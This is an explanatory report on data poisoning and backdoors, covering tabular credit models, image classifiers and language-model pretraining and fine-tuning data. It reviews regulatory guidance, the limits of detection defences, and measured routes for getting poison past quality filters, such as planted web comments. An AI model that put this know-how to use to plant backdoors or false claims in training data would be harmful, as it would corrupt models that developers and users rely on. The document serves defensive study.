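The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) organises its advice by type of attack. Its voluntary reference *Adversarial Machine Learning*, or AI 100-2 (Vassilev, Oprea and colleagues, 2025), separates poisoning that degrades a whole model from targeted poisoning and backdoors. For general degradation, it describes cleaning the training data, on the reasoning that poisoned records usually differ from ordinary ones. It describes targeted poisoning as very hard to defend against, and recommends access controls, validation, and records of provenance and integrity to reduce the risk. This agrees with the table above, where content checks work worst against plausible records aimed at one group.

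*Securing Machine Learning Algorithms* (2021), from the European Union's cybersecurity agency, ENISA, lists vulnerabilities behind each type of attack. For poisoning, they include poor data management, uncontrolled data and no detection of poisoned samples. For attacks on labels, the listed vulnerability is the use of unreliable sources to label data.

One of ENISA's 37 controls is to "control all data used by the ML model". For this control, ENISA asks organisations to judge how much they trust each source, protect integrity along the whole supply chain, verify format and consistency, look for anomalies in the content, and make sure they trust whoever supplied the labels. These tasks include work for both the data manager and the security engineer. ENISA also cautioned that nobody had validated its machine-learning controls in depth, and asked for benchmarks of how well they work.

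### The EU AI Act

The EU AI Act makes some of this advice legally binding for high-risk systems, including those that assess a person's creditworthiness. If the bank operates in the EU and builds its own model for consumer loans, the Act applies to it as the provider.

Article 10 requires training data to be relevant, sufficiently representative and, "to the best extent possible", free of errors and complete for the intended purpose. The provider must also have suitable practices for matters such as data collection, origin, labelling, cleaning and gaps. The article applies to "training, validation and testing" data, where "validation" refers to records that developers set aside to evaluate and adjust a model, not to the checking of data.

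Article 15 covers accuracy, robustness and cybersecurity. It requires, where appropriate, measures to prevent, detect, respond to, resolve and control attacks that manipulate the training data (data poisoning). It also covers tampering with pre-trained components, altered inputs and attacks on confidentiality.

Neither article prescribes a particular check, such as a hash, a signature or a maximum error rate. The bank could document its data thoroughly for Article 10, including the results of every check on the batch of 1,000 loans, and still have record G in its table. Article 15 requires the bank to consider that someone might have put the record there deliberately. An auditor reading both articles should therefore ask who could change the data, as well as how many errors the checks found.

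The high-risk duties were due to start on 2 August 2026 for systems in listed uses such as credit scoring, and a year later for AI that forms part of regulated products such as medical devices. An amending law, the Digital Omnibus on AI, came into force on 27 July 2026 and postponed both dates (The National Law Review, *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force*, 2026). Articles 10 and 15 will now apply to the listed uses, including the bank's credit model, from 2 December 2027, and to AI in regulated products from 2 August 2028.

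## Can validation tell an attack from an honest mistake?

As the eight loans showed, a clerk's mistake and an intruder's edit can leave identical tables, so no program that reads only the table can tell them apart. In a larger dataset, an attacker usually needs many false records, and these may share a pattern that honest mistakes lack. Researchers have tried to use such patterns to find and remove poisoned records before training.

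### Removing outliers

Sanitisation usually relies on the idea that poisoned records must look unusual to be effective. A false record that closely resembles the genuine ones should change a model very little, so the defender removes the most extreme records and trains on the rest.

In *Certified Defenses for Data Poisoning Attacks*, Steinhardt, Koh and Liang (2017) studied two such filters together. One removes records that are too far from the average of their class. The other measures distance only along the line between the two class averages, because that direction matters most for telling the classes apart.

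Tests against known attacks can't rule out a more damaging one, so the group calculated a limit on the damage from any attack that adds records. This limit has the same form as the bound Suya and colleagues used for undefended models, except that the worst record must pass the filter. In the earlier example with 3% poison, a filter that cut the largest possible loss from 20 to 5 would lower the limit on the error rate from 65% to 20%.

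The group first gave the filters the true class averages. On handwritten 1s and 7s and pictures of dogs and fish, no attack they tried raised the error above 4%, even with 30 false records for every 100 genuine ones. The calculated limits were 7% and 10%. But on IMDB reviews, 3% poison raised the error from 12% to 23% despite the filters. The reviews contain almost 90,000 distinct words, many of them irrelevant to the verdict, which gives an attacker many ways to build false records that pass.

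The limit is approximate and holds only under certain assumptions:

- The clean dataset is large enough that a model's loss on it is close to its loss on new cases.
- The filter doesn't remove clean records that matter much to the model.
- The loss is convex, which means that training can't get stuck at a solution worse than the best one. Neural networks don't meet this condition.

Calculating the limit also requires the clean data, which a defender under attack doesn't have. Steinhardt and colleagues therefore present it as a tool for comparing defences at the design stage, not as a guarantee for a system in use. The limit covers only the average error, so a model could stay within it and still fail completely on a small group such as florists.

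### Filters that learn from poisoned data

In practice, the bank has to estimate the averages from a table that may already contain poison. Suppose it has 100 genuine repaid loans with an average debt share of 24%, and its filter removes any repaid loan more than 30 points from the average. If the filter used the true average, it would remove any repaid loan above 54%. But if the table also contains 30 false repaid loans at 63%, the average rises to 33%, the limit rises to 63%, and all the false loans pass. With only three false loans, the attacker could set their debt shares no higher than 54.9% and still get them past the filter.

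In experiments, Steinhardt and colleagues could still certify both picture sets with up to 5% poison when they estimated the averages from the poisoned data. With 30% poison, an attack raised the error from 1% to 40% on the digits and to 22% on the dogs and fish. Poison can't shift a limit chosen without looking at the data, such as a list of permitted words.

In *Stronger Data Poisoning Attacks Break Data Sanitization Defenses*, Koh, Steinhardt and Liang (2018) found that attackers who anticipate outlier filters can defeat a broad range of them. The researchers also tested older attacks that ignored the filters, and these all failed, so a defender who tested only against those would have thought the filters were safe.

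They also point out that outlier filters suit faults that arise independently, such as random noise, while an attacker can plan all the false records together. An outlier filter may therefore be better at finding honest mistakes than attacks. A flag is evidence that a record is unusual, but only weak evidence that somebody planted it.

### Can a backdoor look like a natural pattern?

*Rethinking Backdoor Attacks* (Khaddaj, Leclerc and colleagues, 2023) argues that nobody can detect backdoors in general without assuming something about the data or the attack. The loan table gives a simple version of the argument. Suppose it contains 40 heavily indebted florists who all repaid. A trade association may have guaranteed their loans, or an attacker may have invented all 40 florists. If the 40 rows would be the same in either case, a program that reads only the table has to give the same answer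 for both.

The paper supports the claim with examples rather than a formal proof. Its argument has three premises:

1. Guarantees against poisoning in classical statistics depend on knowing the shape of the clean data, for instance that they follow a bell curve.
2. Nobody has a comparable description of photographs.
3. A trigger can look just like a feature that occurs naturally in the data.

The first premise is uncontroversial. The second is convincing for photographs but less so for loans, because the bank knows, for example, that every outcome should match an entry in its payments ledger.

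For the third, the group pasted computer-generated hats onto pictures of cats in ImageNet and left the labels correct. After training, adding a hat to a picture of something else made the model more likely to predict a cat. The paper describes the edited pictures as "at least somewhat" realistic, so a program that looks for signs of pasting might have caught them, though the paper suggests that better editing would make them harder to spot. An invented number in a table of loans leaves no such signs.

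Khaddaj and colleagues also found that adding a tennis ball to a picture could make an ImageNet model predict "tennis ball", although nobody had tampered with the training data. They count this as a natural backdoor. If the term covers only backdoors that someone planted, the tennis ball effect is an ordinary weakness that an evasion attack could exploit. Under either definition, a model can behave as if it had a backdoor when nobody has attacked it, so this behaviour doesn't prove an attack.

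The argument does not imply that detection always fails. It implies that every detector depends on an assumption, and that an attacker who can break the assumption may get past it. The paper identifies four kinds in existing defences:

| What the defence assumes | Where it can fail |
|---|---|
| Poisoned and clean records form separate groups inside a trained network | An attacker who knows this makes the groups overlap |
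| The trigger has a particular size or shape | The trigger is an ordinary object, such as a hat |
| Poisoned records don't help the model with clean ones | The poisoned records have correct labels, so they can be useful |
| The patterns a model needs all appear in more records than an attacker can poison | The model also needs rare patterns |

The last assumption underlies Deep Partition Aggregation, which takes a majority vote among models trained on separate parts of the data. Because of this assumption, the defence cannot keep the model accurate while guaranteeing protection against more than a small amount of poison.

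### Looking for the strongest pattern

Khaddaj and colleagues propose a different assumption, that the trigger is the strongest feature in the dataset. Let g(k) be the model's average output on examples with some feature when exactly k training examples have that feature. The feature's strength is

s(k) = g(k + 1) − g(k),

the effect of adding one more such example. An effective backdoor has to be strong at some point, because a few poisoned records must take the model from ignoring the trigger to obeying it. If some natural feature were stronger still, an attacker could use that one instead.

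The group tested this on CIFAR-10 in eight settings, training 100,000 small networks for each on random parts of the data. The assumption initially held in seven. In the eighth, 5% of the pictures contained the trigger, and half the dataset already included so many of them that one more made no difference, so the strength was about zero. Training each network on 30% of the data instead of 50% solved the problem. The researchers could diagnose it because they had planted the trigger and knew which pictures contained it, but a defender would not have been able to see why the detector failed.

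Once this was fixed, the group removed the highest-scoring tenth of the pictures, or the highest-scoring fifth in the difficult setting. Networks trained on the rest correctly classified 83% to 85% of pictures with the trigger. Without the defence, the figure was only 20% in one setting. Accuracy on ordinary pictures fell by 1.6 to 3.3 percentage points.

When only 1.5% of the pictures were poisoned, at least 85% of the pictures removed must have been clean. The results are good evidence that a defender can weaken a backdoor without identifying exactly which records are poisoned. The method doesn't identify malice, since a natural pattern can also have a strong effect, as the rare florists might.

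### Trusted examples

One can accept Khaddaj and colleagues' argument and still reply that the defender often knows something from outside the dataset, which can supply the missing assumption. If the bank has checked 1,000 loans against its ledger, it can use them as a reference and look for records that don't fit, provided the reference is trustworthy.

Zeng, Pan and colleagues (2022), in *META-SIFT*, measured what happens when it isn't. They took five defences that rely on a clean reference set and slipped some bad records into it:

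| Defence | Bad records in the reference set | Result with a clean set | Result with the bad records |
|---|---|---|---|
| Frequency detector, which looks for poisoned pictures | 1 of 100 | finds 99.95% of the poison | finds 3.11% |
| MNTD, which looks for poisoned models | 10 of 1,000 | detection score of 99.92, where 50 is chance | 62.78 |
| Neural Cleanse, which removes backdoors | 30 of 1,000 | attack succeeds 18.83% of the time | 62.67% |
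| I-BAU, which removes backdoors | 8 of 1,000 | attack succeeds 12.58% of the time | 81.82% |
| MW-Net, which trains despite wrong labels | 20 of 100 | model accuracy of 91.18% | 81.84% |

Choosing the reference set at random is therefore risky. If 1% of a dataset is poisoned, a random sample of 100 records will include at least one poisoned record about 63% of the time, and a single one ruined the frequency detector. Having people inspect the records doesn't solve this. They were good, though not perfect, at spotting changed labels, but they did little better than chance when the attack made small changes to a picture and left its label correct.

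META-SIFT tries to find a clean reference set inside the untrusted data, so it needs no verified records. It assumes that poisoned records follow different patterns from clean ones. A model trained on the clean part should therefore do badly on the poisoned part, so the program searches for the split where a model trained on one part does worst on the other. Zeng and colleagues report that, under a wide range of attacks, every record it selected was clean and the selected sets were large enough to support existing defences. This result depends on attacks leaving the kind of difference that the program looks for.

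Selecting some records that are almost certainly clean is much easier than finding all the poisoned ones. In *SAGE*, Han, Atefi and colleagues (2026) used META-SIFT in reverse, removing the 1,000 pictures it ranked lowest. In the attacks without triggers on CIFAR-10, this removed on average at most 105 of the 500 poisoned pictures. META-SIFT wasn't built for that task, so this doesn't contradict the original META-SIFT results.

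### Two confirmed attacks and twenty clean pictures

SAGE itself uses verified examples of both kinds. For CIFAR-10, the default set has 22 pictures, of which 20 are clean, two from each class, and two are confirmed poison. A network trained on a separate collection of pictures measures how similar each remaining picture is to these 22. The program then takes a weighted vote:

score = total weight of the poisoned examples ÷ total weight of all examples,

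where an example's weight grows exponentially with its similarity. It removes any picture that scores at least one half.

Against three attacks without triggers, SAGE found on average at least 480 of the 500 poisoned pictures in every setting. It cut the attacks' success rate, which had ranged from 15% to 100%, to at most 5%. It removed about 770 to 1,000 pictures, less than 2% of the dataset, and 35% to 51% of those were clean.

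It did less well elsewhere. On Tiny ImageNet, a dataset with 200 classes, it found 126 of 250 poisoned pictures. On CIFAR-10, it reduced the success rates of four kinds of backdoor from about 90% or more to between 13% and 46%.

Getting even a few verified examples can take a lot of work, because someone must first prove that two records are poisoned. If 1% of the data is poisoned and an inspector checks records at random without making mistakes, finding two takes about 200 checks. If 100 records in a million are poisoned, it takes about 20,000. The clean examples also need to cover every class. Choosing them at random without regard to class caused the program to remove 1,500 to 2,200 clean pictures, several times as many as before.

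Han and colleagues did not test what happens if one of the supposedly clean examples is poisoned, or if an attacker designs the poison to evade SAGE. They acknowledge that an attacker could make the poisoned records less similar to each other, which would undermine the method's central assumption. A bank that confirms two false records from one attacker would also have little reason to expect a second attacker's records to resemble them.

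### Rare poison and false alarms

Even an accurate detector produces mostly false alarms when poison is rare. Suppose a million records include 100 poisoned ones, and a detector flags 95% of the poisoned records and 1% of the clean ones. It flags 95 poisoned records and 9,999 clean ones, so under 1% of the flagged records are poisoned.

In general, the share of flagged records that are poisoned is

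rs / (rs + (1 − r)f),

where r is the poison rate, s is the share of poison that the detector catches, and f is the share of clean records that it wrongly flags. Raising s to 100% hardly helps here, since it adds only five poisoned records to the pile. For half of the flagged records to be poisoned, the detector could wrongly flag only one clean record in about 10,500.

SAGE's results on CIFAR-10 depended heavily on the share of the data that was poisoned. Poisoned pictures made up 1% of the dataset and about half or more of the pictures SAGE removed. In a typical setting, it wrongly removed about 0.7% of the clean pictures. If 100 records in a million were poisoned, the same error rates would remove about 7,000 clean records and 97 poisoned ones, so only 1.4% of the removed records would be poisoned.

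A second detector could help a lot if its errors were independent of the first one's. With the same error rates, both detectors would flag about 90 of the poisoned records and only 100 of the clean ones. But detectors tend to flag the same unusual records, so the real improvement would probably be smaller. Comparing flagged loans with the ledger is a better second check, because its errors have a different source.

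### Honest errors among the flagged records

Noisy data make false alarms worse. Suppose the attacker's 100 false records all have wrong labels, and clerks have also mislabelled 50,000 of the million records by accident. A label audit that catches 95% of all wrong labels, whatever their cause, and wrongly flags 1% of the correct ones would flag

- 95 deliberate errors
- 47,500 honest errors
- 9,499 correct labels.

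Only about one in 600 flagged records would then come from the attacker. If better procedures had cut the honest errors to 5,000, the figure would be one in 156. Cleaner data would make the attack easier to find, though still hard.

Errors also make the detector less certain. Suppose that 95% of a certain kind of borrower repay. In a clean table, the model gives "defaulted" a probability of 5%, so an audit that flags labels with a probability below 10% will flag a false default. If random mistakes flip a fifth of the labels, only 77% of these borrowers appear to repay. The probability of "defaulted" rises to 23%, and the audit no longer flags the false default.

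These figures are calculated, not measured. The MW-Net result in the table above gives them some experimental support, since ordinary mislabelled records in the reference set were enough to weaken that defence. A direct test would add different numbers of honest errors to a poisoned dataset and measure how much of the poison a detector still found.

In *Not All Poisons are Created Equal*, Yang, Liu and Mirzasoleiman (2022) give another reason to doubt that a model's disagreement with a record is a good sign of an attack. They studied attacks that slightly alter training pictures so that the model misclassifies one chosen picture. Removing the training pictures with the highest loss, or those the model was least confident about, removed many clean pictures and failed to eliminate the poisoned ones that made the attack work. They didn't vary label noise, but both methods are commonly used to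 look for mislabelled records.

### Gradual and abrupt changes

The timing of a change might help distinguish an attack from an honest mistake when the contents of the records don't. NSA and its partners say in their guidance that gradual change is more likely to be drift and abrupt change is more likely to be an attack, because attackers often want to affect a model quickly and strongly. But drift can also be abrupt. The guidance lists a company merger among the causes of drift, and a merger can change a bank's customers overnight.

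The probability that an abrupt change is an attack depends on how common attacks are. Suppose one change in 100 is an attack, and 80% of attacks are abrupt but only 20% of honest changes are. Then about 4% of abrupt changes are attacks, compared with 0.25% of gradual ones. An abrupt change deserves more attention, but it is still far more likely to be honest.

An attacker can evade validation by poisoning data slowly. Suppose a bank compares each month's loans with the previous month's and raises an alarm if any category's share changes by more than 5 percentage points. An attacker who shifts a share by one point a month never triggers the alarm, although the total change after a year is 12 points. The bank could detect this change by also comparing each month's loans with those from a fixed, earlier month. But an ordinary economic downturn could produce the same slow 12-point shift, so the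 bank would know that its data had changed but not why.

*Gray-Box Poisoning of Continuous Malware Ingestion Pipelines* (Dolejš, Jureček and Lórencz, 2026) tested poisoning of a malware detector that retrains on newly collected files. The researchers altered malware to look harmless, and it entered the training data with the label "harmless". As a defence, they used three models that each examined different properties of a file. The system accepted a file only if all three agreed.

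This filter caught 95.6% of the most heavily altered files and kept 84.5% of the clean data. But those altered files did little damage. When they made up 6.73% of the training data, the share of malware that the detector caught fell from 94.7% to 93.1%. The most lightly altered files reduced that share to 86.0%, although they made up only 2.85% of the training data. The paper reports that one of the three models is also good at spotting this lighter alteration, but the 95.6% figure applies only to the heavy version.

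Some of the loss probably came from a stricter cut-off. The detector poisoned with lightly altered files also flagged fewer harmless files by mistake, 0.9% instead of 3.2%, and its ability to rank files by risk hardly changed. The filter would also hold back many clean files, about 87,000 a day if a company received 560,000. That daily volume is the paper's figure for new malware samples.

Dolejš and colleagues added the poison in a single step, so their study can't show whether a slow attack would succeed. The results do suggest that the size of an alteration is a poor guide to its harm. The altered files also did no noticeable damage when correctly labelled "malware". The harm came from the wrong label, so an analyst who mislabelled the same files by accident would have caused the same harm.

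### Removing records without proving intent

A defender often doesn't need to determine intent, because a harmful record damages the model whoever created it. NSA's guidance recommends keeping suspicious data out of storage and removing suspicious records before training, without requiring evidence that somebody planted them. In the example with a million records, deleting everything the detector flagged would remove about 1% of the bank's data, including 95 of the 100 poisoned records.

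A defence may work without finding most of the poison. Yang and colleagues found that when they trained a network from scratch, only about 8% of the pictures poisoned by one attack were responsible for its success. Their defence, EPIC, drops pictures that push the model's parameters in an unusual direction during training. When Han and colleagues tested EPIC against the same attack, it removed fewer than 60 of the 500 poisoned pictures on average, but the attack's success rate fell from at least 75% to at most 10%.

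To provide that protection, EPIC removed about 20,000 of the 50,000 training pictures, and accuracy on ordinary pictures fell from 95% to 88%. Deleting the same number at random would have removed about 200 poisoned pictures, more than three times as many as EPIC did. The result fits the idea that only a few poisoned pictures matter, though losing so much data may have weakened the attack in other ways.

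Deletion may also harm a few people more than others. Suppose the bank's million records include 2,000 florists, and the detector wrongly flags 1,000 of them because their finances are unusual. Deleting all the flagged records loses the bank 1% of its data overall but half of its records on florists. Its model will then be less accurate for florists, and an attacker will need fewer false records to outweigh the genuine ones that remain. Correcting records from the ledger avoids this, but somebody has to check each record first.

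Deletion can also remove accurate information. Deleting the record of a deliberate default protects the model from that borrower's scheme, but deleting the record of every surprising default would make lending look safer than it is.

Intent still matters for what the bank does next. If a clerk misunderstood what counts as a default, the bank can explain the rule and correct the clerk's other records. If an intruder made the change, there may be more false records that the detector missed, and the intruder can try again because deleting the record doesn't close the route by which it entered the table. To find that route, the bank needs records of who supplied and changed the data. Even those may show only that the entry came from a clerk's account, not whether the clerk made a mistake, lied or had a password stolen.

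## Do quality filters keep poison out of language-model training data?

Nobody can check the billions of web pages used to train a language model against a trusted record. Developers instead use quality filters, programs that decide which pages are good enough to include. They built these filters to remove spam and broken pages, so any protection against poison is a side effect.

### From web page to training text

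Most developers start with Common Crawl, a public archive of web pages. *Olmo 3* (2025), the technical report on a language model with openly documented training data, describes an initial collection of 252.6 billion documents. According to *FLUX* (2026), public filtering pipelines differ in their details but share largely the same design. The usual steps are:

1. A program extracts the main text from each page and discards menus, scripts and layout.
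2. A small classifier identifies the language. Olmo's pipeline keeps a page only if the classifier gives it more than a 65% chance of being English.
3. Simple rules check the text's form. They drop pages that are very short, repeat themselves or contain too many symbols. One common rule requires most words to contain a letter.
4. Deduplication removes copies and near-copies.
5. A learned quality score ranks the remaining pages, and the developer keeps those above a threshold.

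The order of the filters varies. *From Data to Device* (2026) describes a small German model whose data pipeline runs the checks that need the least compute first, so that the more demanding ones have less text to process.

Some pipelines also exclude websites on a blocklist. Apart from that, these steps don't take into account who wrote a page, and none of them checks whether its content is true. Deduplication would reduce 250 identical poisoned documents to one, but not 250 that differ in wording.

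### What a quality score recognises

A quality score comes from a model that learned from labelled examples. *A Survey on Large Language Models with some Insights on their Capabilities* (2025) describes a common version, which uses curated text such as Wikipedia as good examples and spam as bad ones. *PLLuM* (2025), which presents a family of Polish models, trained a classifier on 2,520 documents that people had labelled as high or low quality, using statistics about each document's characters, words and sentences. *Tucano 2 Cool* (2026), which presents Portuguese models, had a language model rate 700,000 documents for educational quality and toxicity, and trained its filters on the ratings.

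The score therefore measures how closely a page resembles the good examples, so a false medical article written in the style of an encyclopaedia scores highly.

Zhang, Jiang and colleagues (2026) tested whether quality filters keep poison out in *Anti-AI in the Wild*, using the output of Poison Fountain, a protest project that feeds faulty text and code to web crawlers. They collected 2,000 responses and checked a sample of 322 by hand. About two thirds of the sample contained at least one defect, such as broken logic, a misused programming function or an invented fact. They then ran all 2,000 responses through reconstructions of four public pipelines.

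The filtering pipeline from StarCoder2, a language model for programming, kept 93.6% of the Poison Fountain code and 95.0% of ordinary code from GitHub. Of the code samples checked by hand, 66.5% were defective before filtering and 65.2% afterwards. Nearly all the defective code was syntactically valid, and the pipeline doesn't test what code does.

Results for text depended on the pipeline:

| Pipeline | Poison Fountain text kept | Genuine technical documentation kept |
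|---|---|---|
| C4 | 50.8% | 55.3% |
| FineWeb | 13.0% | 0.3% |
| DCLM | 0.1% | 0.2% |

The low figures for FineWeb and DCLM do not look like good protection when compared with the last column. Most Poison Fountain text imitates technical documentation, and a rule requiring most words to contain a letter caused most of the removals. DCLM's learned score, used alone, placed 42.6% of the false text above its threshold, compared with 11.2% of real English pages from an unfiltered crawl.

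Zhang and colleagues did not train a model on this material, so they can't say how much harm it would do. The result for code also applies only if somebody uploads the material to public repositories, because StarCoder2 isn't trained on web pages.

Between January and June 2026, Common Crawl stored 564 distinct documents from three sites that generate text to poison or trap crawlers. The released FineWeb dataset contains one earlier page, generated by Nepenthes, a program that traps crawlers in an endless maze of meaningless pages. A search of two of the crawls behind FineWeb found 36 Nepenthes pages. The reconstructed filters kept 3.0% of such pages, so about one of the 36 should have got through. One page of nonsense is unlikely to affect a model, but the match suggests that the reconstruction behaves like the real pipeline.

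### From a website comment to the corpus

An attacker can add text to many other people's websites by posting comments. *Pretraining Data Can Be Poisoned through Computational Propaganda* (Graf, Hajishirzi and colleagues, 2026) estimates the chance that a comment planted on a randomly chosen page would reach a training set.

The researchers scanned 181,857 pages from Common Crawl and found comments on 3.4% of them. In archived copies of pages with comments, they replaced the comments with their own short questions and answers, averaging 37.5 words. They then ran the copies through the pipeline for Dolma 3, the dataset behind Olmo 3. They posted nothing on real websites. The last column below applies their rates to 190,000 attempts.

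| Stage | Share that passes | Pages left from 190,000 |
|---|---|---|
| The page has comments | 3.4% | 6,460 |
| The planted comment survives text extraction | 71.9% | 4,645 |
| The page passes the rules on form | 28.8% | 1,338 |
| The page passes the English filters | 40.4% | 540 |
| The page passes the quality score | 47.1% | 255 |

The last three rates multiply to 5.5%, the share of extracted comments that survive filtering. The chance of getting through every stage is

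0.034 × 0.719 × 0.055 ≈ 0.0013, or 0.13%.

The paper's introduction gives 0.15% without explaining the difference. Rounding in the stage rates is too small to account for it, so 0.13% is better supported. In Souly and colleagues' models, 250 poisoned documents were enough to plant a backdoor. To place that many, an attacker would need about 190,000 attempts at 0.13% (250/0.0013), or about 167,000 at 0.15%. A program that posts comments automatically could make either number of attempts.

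Filtering removed almost 95% of the pages with extracted comments, but mostly for reasons unrelated to the poison. When Graf and colleagues left the original comments in place, 7.2% of pages survived filtering, compared with 5.5% of pages with planted comments. They consider the effect insignificant, although it is a relative drop of nearly a quarter. They also had a language model revise planted comments over several rounds using feedback from the filters, but this did not significantly improve survival. This is probably because the filters score whole pages, and a comment is usually a small part of a page.

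The figure of 190,000 is only a rough guide. It assumes that an attacker can post on every page that shows comments, but many sites require an account or block spam. According to an appendix to the paper, about 23% of pages with comments have a comment form that needs no account. If that share is right, the attacker would need more than 800,000 attempts, but this estimate is also uncertain because the appendix's page totals don't match those in the main text. On the other hand, an attacker could save a lot of work by skipping pages that have no comments.

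The calculation also combines two different kinds of poison. Souly and colleagues used whole documents with hundreds of random tokens, while Graf and colleagues measured the survival of short, readable comments. Nobody has shown that 250 such comments would plant a backdoor.

Graf and colleagues add that 0.13% of Common Crawl is more than all of Wikipedia, which supplies 0.067% of the documents in Dolma 3. But an attacker would have to try every page in the crawl to reach 0.13%.

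Advertisers can put text on other people's pages, but that text never reaches the quality filters. The group found no text advertisements in more than a million advertising slots in archived pages. About 93% of the slots were empty placeholders, which a browser fills only when somebody opens the page. The group also loaded 10,000 pages with a program that works like a browser. Most of the advertisements then appeared in separate frames that text extraction can't read, and none of the remaining text came from an advertiser.

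### Rewriting the text before training

Some developers use a language model to rewrite web pages in cleaner prose before training on them. Graf and colleagues tested whether this removes poison. They took pages that had passed every filter, had GPT-4o-mini paraphrase each paragraph in the style of Wikipedia, and checked what poison remained.

- Random characters, intended to teach a model to produce gibberish, survived in 1.2% of documents.
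- Word-for-word repetition, intended to make a model repeat its instructions, survived in 1.0%.
- A trigger string for harmful answers survived in 6.7%, although the harmful content itself survived in 70.0%.
- Claims that one company or product was better than another survived in 65.3%.

Rewriting training text is a promising defence against backdoors that depend on an exact, unusual string. It is much less effective against false claims, because a good paraphrase preserves them, and it may put a crudely written one into polished, encyclopaedic prose.

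### The effect on small models

Graf and colleagues tested whether planted claims change a model's preferences. They trained models with 65 million to 1.3 billion parameters on Dolma 3 text mixed with poison that favoured one member of a pair, such as Boeing over Airbus. They then measured how often a model assigned a higher probability to a sentence favouring Boeing than to the same sentence with the names swapped.

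When poison made up 0.1% of the training tokens, the largest model's preference for the attacker's choice rose 19 percentage points, from 52.5% to 71.5%. The smallest model shifted by about as much. The models then went through instruction tuning, which is further training on example conversations to teach a model to answer requests. These conversations contained no poison, and the shift fell to 7.4 points in the smallest model and 2.6 in the largest.

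This fits with Souly and colleagues' finding that the poison's effect weakened when clean text followed it. The result is mildly reassuring, but the largest model was tiny by commercial standards. The decline was also not perfectly steady, since the 709-million-parameter model kept a shift of 0.9 points, less than the larger one. With 20 test questions for each pair of names, differences of a point or two mean little.

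The doses were also much larger than 250 comments would supply. The 1.3-billion-parameter model trained on about 52 billion tokens, so even the lowest poison rate, 0.001%, came to about 520,000 poisoned tokens. At roughly 50 tokens each, 250 comments would contain about 12,500. At the 0.001% rate, the model's preference shifted by 11.2 points before instruction tuning and 2.3 points after it. The paper gives good evidence that comments can reach the corpus, and separate evidence that readable claims can influence a model, but it didn't test the two together at a realistic dose.

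### Selecting examples for fine-tuning

Fine-tuning uses thousands of examples instead of billions of pages, so developers can score each one more carefully. *High-quality Data Do not Mean Safe! Poisoning LLMs after Data Selection* (Li, Chen and colleagues, 2026) tested whether selecting the highest-scoring examples protects a model's safety training, which teaches it to refuse harmful requests.

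Selection removed many openly harmful examples because they tended to score badly. In one test with 100 harmful examples among 2,000, dropping the lowest-scoring 30% left six of the harmful ones. But results varied with the scoring method and the dataset, and some harmful examples survived even very strict selection. Malicious examples that looked harmless were much harder to remove because their scores overlapped with those of ordinary examples.

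Strict selection can raise the harmful share of the data. Suppose a dataset has 100 harmful examples and 1,900 harmless ones, and the developer keeps only the 200 that score best. If 20 of those are harmful, selection has removed 80% of the harmful examples, but their share has doubled from 5% to 10%. This happens whenever a filter keeps a larger fraction of the harmful examples than of the harmless ones. Li and colleagues saw the harmful share rise with one of the methods they tested.

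In one paper, researchers fine-tuned a model on examples that had scored in the top tenth, and it gave more harmful answers. Training on these examples mostly moved the model's parameters in a direction that conflicted with its safety training. The researchers also showed that attackers can craft malicious examples that pass selection and still weaken a model's safety.

Ordinary training data can also cause this weakening. In a control experiment, Li and colleagues fine-tuned Llama 2, an older Meta model, on ordinary examples after removing harmful content. The model's average harmfulness still rose from 1.13 to 2.25 on a scale from 1 to 5. A high quality score therefore doesn't establish that an example is safe to train on, even if nobody planted it. Developers have to test the finished model's safety as well as check its data.

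### Poison in crowdsourced examples

Some companies collect fine-tuning examples from the public. *The Privacy Fallacy of Crowdsourced Fine-Tuning* (Furukawa and Oprea, 2026) studies a contributor who wants the fine-tuned model to reveal other people's questions. With 50 poisoned examples, the share of those questions that one model reproduced almost word for word rose from 2.38% to 8.84%.

One study tested filters on a mix of 100 poisoned examples and 5,040 ordinary mathematics questions and answers. Three of the filters were programs that look for unusual text, each applied to the questions, the answers and both together. Another filter was a language model that judged each example on criteria including relevance, safety and privacy.

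The best result was an F1 score of 0.378, from a program that checked only the answers. It flagged about 39% of the poisoned examples, and about 37% of the examples it flagged were poisoned. Five of the ten combinations found no poison. The language-model judge flagged 4% of the poisoned examples, and only 1.7% of the examples it flagged were poisoned. Picking examples at random would have given a slightly higher share, since 1.9% of the dataset was poisoned.

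The poisoned examples were on topic, well written and contained nothing harmful, so they would have met most definitions of good data. Like outlier filters on tables, the detectors could flag only what looked unusual. Furukawa and Oprea also helped the three anomaly detectors by setting them to flag 2% of the examples, roughly the true share of poison, which a real defender would not know. The test used only one dataset, so detectors might do better or worse on other subjects.

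### What strict filtering removes

A developer could respond to these results by raising the quality threshold. *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026), which describes filtering 245 billion web pages, notes that every filtering decision trades quality against quantity. Filtering also removes some areas of knowledge more than others, and *Toward Cross-Lingual Quality Classifiers for Multilingual Pretraining Data Selection* (2026) found that which areas remain depends heavily on the examples used to define quality.

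*MoganBert-TR* (2026), a Turkish project, first accepted only documents in the top three quality grades. Its developers then found that most documents in the next grade down were genuine news, stock-market reports, recipes and articles. Many that seemed to be spam just happened to contain suspicious strings, such as "bet" inside the word "Betondan", so the developers lowered the threshold.

In *Data Caricatures*, Deas, Vente and colleagues (2025) tested 16 automatic filters on web pages in African American Language, a variety of English with its own consistent grammar, and in the mainstream English associated with white Americans. Thirteen of the filters were more likely to remove the pages in African American Language.

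They also estimated that African American Language made up 0.18% of documents in RedPajama-v2, which has had little filtering, and 0.0009% in FineWeb-Edu, which keeps only educational text. These datasets differ in other ways, so filtering may not explain the whole gap. C4 allows a cleaner comparison because it exists with and without a filter that drops any page containing a listed offensive word. By the paper's counts, the filter removed about 8% of all documents but 37% of those identified as African American Language.

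A program made the identifications, and they are unreliable for single pages. When native speakers checked a sample from C4, they found features of the dialect in fewer than half of the texts. Some of the rest were lists of search terms or rappers' names. Even so, the comparison suggests that the word filter removes text associated with Black speakers and culture at a much higher rate than other text. *From Data to Device* describes a milder rule based on the proportion of offensive words, so that a page isn't removed for containing just one.

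The lost text also matters for security, because poison is harder to outweigh when a topic has few genuine documents. Suppose a crawl contains 1,000 genuine pages of technical documentation and 100 Poison Fountain pages that imitate them. At the rates Zhang and colleagues measured for FineWeb, about 3 genuine pages and 13 false ones would survive, raising the false share from 9% to about 80%. This is an extreme case, and the C4 rates would leave the false share almost unchanged, but it shows that a strict filter can make the data on a topic worse.

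Separate rules for different kinds of text would avoid some of these losses. The Beam developers sorted pages by subject before applying quality scores, used different classifiers for code and science, and used none for mathematics. Graf and colleagues suggest that developers could remove comments or filter them separately from the rest of the page. Removing comments would block the route they studied, but would also remove a lot of informal writing.

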